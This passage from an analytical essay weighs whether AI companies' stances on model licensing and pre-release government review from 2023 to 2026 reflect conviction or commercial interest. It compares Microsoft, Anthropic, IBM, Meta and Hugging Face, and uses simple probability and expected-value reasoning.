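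| Company | Business that the view favors | Related view or practice before 2023 | First clear position on licenses or checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure on sale from 2010; stake in OpenAI from 2019; GPT-4 on Azure from March 2023 | Asked for laws on facial recognition in July 2018 | Asked for licenses in May 2023 |
| Anthropic | Founded in 2021; Claude on sale from March 2023 | Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016 | Asked for mandatory tests in June and July 2023 |
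| IBM | Sold Watson to businesses from the early 2010s; watsonx announced in May 2023 | Proposed precision regulation in January 2020 | Rejected licenses by October 2023 |
| Meta | Advertising since the 2000s; Llama 2 released in July 2023 | Its AI lab published research from 2013 | LeCun attacked licensing plans in October 2023; the company defended developers' choice of release in March 2024 |
| Hugging Face | Founded in 2016; later hosted models | Published open-source language-model code in 2018 | Asked for evaluation before commercial deployment in June 2023 |

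Anthropic has the best claim to have held its view before it had a market position to protect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016 and that his view of them led to the founding of Anthropic. He wrote this with a company to defend, so papers from the time are better evidence than his later account of his motives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote in 2016, deals with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. It doesn't ask for regulation. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. So before Anthropic existed, he was worried about AI's dangers and worked at a company that had kept weights private because of them. But a demand for the government to test models can't be dated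 that early.

In 2018 Brad Smith asked for laws on facial recognition, which Microsoft sold, but these were rules on a particular use. Microsoft asked for licenses on models only after it had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, as we would expect if it acted from self-interest. But the timing also fits Microsoft's stated reason for licensing, that models like GPT-4 had abilities their developers hadn't foreseen, because no such model existed in 2018.

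IBM proposed precision regulation before ChatGPT was released, but the idea already suited its business. IBM was selling AI to companies at the time, and in 2018 it had started selling software that checked AI systems for bias. The timing of IBM's support for open release is stronger evidence of conviction, because Arvind Krishna defended open models in 2023, before IBM began publishing the weights of its Granite language models in May 2024.

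Meta's advertising business predates its views on AI, and it meant the company could afford to give models away. Still, Yann LeCun's lab had been publishing papers and code for years before Meta had a language model that could take customers from OpenAI. OpenAI didn't exist when the lab opened, so the lab's openness probably had little to do with wanting to hurt it. But sharing research in 2013 is very different from opposing a license for the world's most capable models.

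Hugging Face started with a chatbot for teenagers. Its open-source code became far more popular than the chatbot, and the company then built its business around sharing models. The company was therefore sharing code openly before its business depended on openness, though the founders may simply have noticed what people wanted.

### What a proposal costs its author

A company that proposes a rule against its own interest gives better evidence of conviction than one that proposes a convenient rule. But the harm to the company has to be large compared with the benefit, because a company that only wants to look responsible will readily accept a small loss.

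Suppose a senator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or calculating, and the company offers to publish a summary of its safety tests. Perhaps 90 percent of sincere companies would make this offer, but so would 80 percent of calculating ones, because it is easy and looks good. The offer should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the company is sincere only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. An offer that 40 percent of sincere companies but only 5 percent of calculating ones would make should raise it to about 89 percent.

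Even a very expensive proposal can be cheap to make if Congress is unlikely to adopt it. Let p be the chance that the rule passes, G the company's gain from weaker rivals, C its cost of compliance, and R the value of the good publicity from asking for the rule. The company can expect

**p(G − C) + R**

In the earlier example where approval took six months, a license left Alder $30 million a year worse off. If the bill has a 2 percent chance of passing, the expected loss is only $600,000 a year. Praise from a few senators might well be worth more than that to Alder.

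Most of the evidence from 2023 is weaker because it concerns laws that might never pass. Microsoft made a real offer to accept a burden when it asked that Azure need a license, but the size of that burden was unknown and Congress never came close to imposing it. Amodei admitted that strict tests could slow down the whole industry, which would be a bigger burden, but it also depended on a law that might never pass.

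IBM gave up an advantage over OpenAI and Google by opposing licenses, but it also protected its supply of free models to resell. There is no good estimate of which was worth more. Meta gave up nothing by opposing licensing. Hugging Face asked for audits and documentation, but it already required some documentation, and much of the extra work would have fallen on the developers who used its site.

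Anthropic's more recent proposals are better evidence, partly because they exempt small companies. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Cedar and Birch, the small competitors in the earlier example, would both be exempt, and Birch could go on posting its weights. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive small companies out of business with paperwork. It fits better with a plan to slow down other large developers, which would have the same duties as Anthropic.

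Some of the terms would also hurt Anthropic. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and a developer that followed every rule could still be sued under state law. A company that wanted a license to protect it from liability would have asked for fines that don't grow with revenue and for immunity from state lawsuits if it followed the rules.

The steps a company takes alone are even better evidence. They are certain to burden the company but don't burden its rivals, so they can't be an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models.

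The two weeks appear to have cost little, but the postponement could be expensive for a company in a close race. It is probably the strongest evidence that something other than profit affects Anthropic's decisions. But Anthropic published no estimate of what it lost, and it announced the postponement in an essay asking Congress for legislation, where the announcement was bound to help its case. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

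Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on November 30, the day the essay came out. The rise doesn't establish that the market expected regulation to help Anthropic, as a critic might conclude, because shares move for many reasons and investors may have doubted that Congress would act at all.

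### Microsoft's change of mind

If business interest explains a company's stance on licensing, the stance should change when the company's business changes and otherwise stay roughly the same. Microsoft is the best test because its stance changed so much.

On May 8, 2025, almost two years after asking the Senate for licensing, Brad Smith testified to a different Senate committee. Its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, asked the witnesses how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman, the first to answer, said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and warned that "pre-approval requirements" would "really slow innovation" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing*).

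The question was leading, and Smith had a few seconds to answer. He might still have wanted a narrow license for a handful of models. But in 2023 he had compared AI licensing to the certification of a Boeing plane, which is prior approval in the ordinary sense, and he didn't defend the idea now when he had an obvious chance. He did say the country needed NIST to set standards, which Altman thought unnecessary.

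Microsoft's business had not changed nearly as much. It still had a huge cloud service and a large stake in OpenAI, although Azure had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025. If closed models and data centers had made Microsoft want licenses in 2023, they should still have done so in 2025. Conviction doesn't explain the change very well either. Models had become more capable by 2025, so someone who had feared the models of 2023 had more reason to want licensing.

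Politics easily explains the change. President Trump had returned to office in January 2025 and set about removing what he saw as barriers to AI. Even Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the committee, said he didn't think anybody there was proposing European-style preapproval. A call for licenses, which had pleased the senators in charge of the 2023 hearing, would have annoyed those in charge in 2025. Smith may also have been persuaded by the argument about competition with China, which he stressed throughout his testimony. Either way, the episode suggests that Microsoft's support for licensing, whatever its cause, was not very firm.

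### A voluntary review that may work like a license

The political climate shifted again on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials use a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and decide which ones the order covers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

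The system is voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the section that says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An official told CBS News that the detailed rules were ready (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration didn't publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described critics' fear that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

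By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. That is reasonable if companies don't dare to refuse a review, but they have no legal duty to submit to one. The arrangement matters here because a company could now accept government checks before release without asking for a license, and most of the big developers did.

Microsoft was among them. In May, before the order, it, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. By July, Smith was saying that frontier models needed assessment before release. This brought him partway back to his 2023 position, and the White House had by then moved in the same direction.

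### Anthropic as a challenger and as the leader

Anthropic's business changed more than Microsoft's. In 2023 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it was ahead and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain from rules that keep companies in their current positions, so if self-interest explains Anthropic's views, it should have become more supportive of such rules.

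Anthropic's position moved closer to licensing in some ways. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass tests before release. On November 30, 2026 he proposed that the government should also be able to block training and internal use if they posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted a "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Depending on the details, this could preserve Anthropic's lead, or it could slow only the leading companies and let the rest catch up. Anthropic still didn't ask for companies to need a license to build models, but letting the government block a training run is close to requiring a license for that run.

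Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the commentator saanyaojha answered that Amodei had made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is a good reply to the crudest version of the accusation, because Anthropic asked for mandatory tests when it was behind, so leading the race can't be why it first wanted them.

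But Anthropic didn't hold that position steadily in between. In July 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to greatly narrow a bill's powers to act against developers before any harm had occurred, and in 2025 it mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so Anthropic decided transparency was the right policy for the time. He says the time for binding rules came in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models were at hacking.

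The explanation is plausible for 2024 and 2025 but fits 2023 badly, because Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests that July even though he knew good ones didn't exist yet. Anthropic may have changed its mind about writing rules so early. Or it may have concluded that Congress wouldn't pass them, and Amodei does say that measures such as transparency laws had felt like "all that was possible".

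Anthropic's draft legislation also turned out milder than its essays. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The November essay's standard of "unacceptable risk" is broader. The word "imminently" could matter a great deal, because if a model helps someone design a weapon, the harm may come a year later. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The revised text should be better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to accept.

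### IBM, Meta and Hugging Face

IBM changed the least. In the fall of 2025, Krishna told Axios, in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, that existing laws could catch people who misused AI. He wanted federal legislation and regretted that an attempt to suspend state AI laws had failed. In May 2026, shortly before the executive order, he still thought regulators should focus on how AI is used, but Fox Business also quoted him accepting national security reviews of models if the government decided "within a few days or a few weeks". The order's 30 days is at the upper end of that range.

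Accepting a quick review is a small concession for IBM, whose models are unlikely to need one. Its chief executive's opposition to "bloated bureaucracy" is consistent with what he said in 2023, and IBM still mainly sells software and services to companies. Because neither his position nor the business has changed much, IBM's record can't show whether his position depends on the business.

Meta's case is more revealing because its commitment to openness weakened. The company had always reserved the right to choose what to release, but in 2023 and 2024 it mostly argued for release. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence. From then on, Meta's stated policy was to decide case by case, and it no longer promised that its best models would be open.

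If Meta had opposed licensing only because an open-weight developer can't meet the conditions, its opposition should have softened as well. There is little sign that it did. The Washington Times (2026) reported claims by others that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House adviser David Sacks had opposed an earlier draft of Trump's order. The industry reportedly feared that the draft's longer review period would delay products, which is a problem for both open and closed developers.

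Zuckerberg then reportedly drafted the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Meta signed it, while Microsoft attended but didn't sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes commitments to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The reports about Zuckerberg's role are secondhand, but together they suggest that Meta wants to keep decisions about release for itself, whether or not it publishes the weights. Commercial interest or a general distrust of government control could explain that more easily than a belief in open models.

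Hugging Face said less about requirements in 2025 than it had in its 2023 comment to NTIA. In March 2025 it sent the White House its advice for a national AI plan (Hugging Face, 2025). It asked for public computing power for open-source projects, better documentation, and federal standards for measuring energy efficiency, like the Energy Star labels on refrigerators. It did not mention licenses or government approval before release.

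Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed both documents, so new staff with different opinions can't fully explain the difference. The company had grown from hosting about 200,000 shared models to more than 1.5 million, but its business was the same. The most likely reason is that the two administrations asked different questions. NTIA asked how to hold AI developers accountable, while the Trump White House asked how to keep America ahead, and a company that hosts open models would naturally use the second request to ask for support.

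Politics could therefore explain several of the changes about as well as business can: Smith's retreat in 2025 and partial return in 2026, Anthropic's turn to transparency laws, and Hugging Face's silence. It could even explain the timing of Amodei's November essay, which came out weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress.

The new Congress will provide a better test. If Smith asks for licenses again once the committee chairs favor regulation, and Microsoft's business hasn't changed much, that will be further evidence that he adjusts his advice to his audience. The test will still be imperfect, because companies that expect a veto can ask for strict rules without much risk of having to live under them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever AI regulation Democrats passed.
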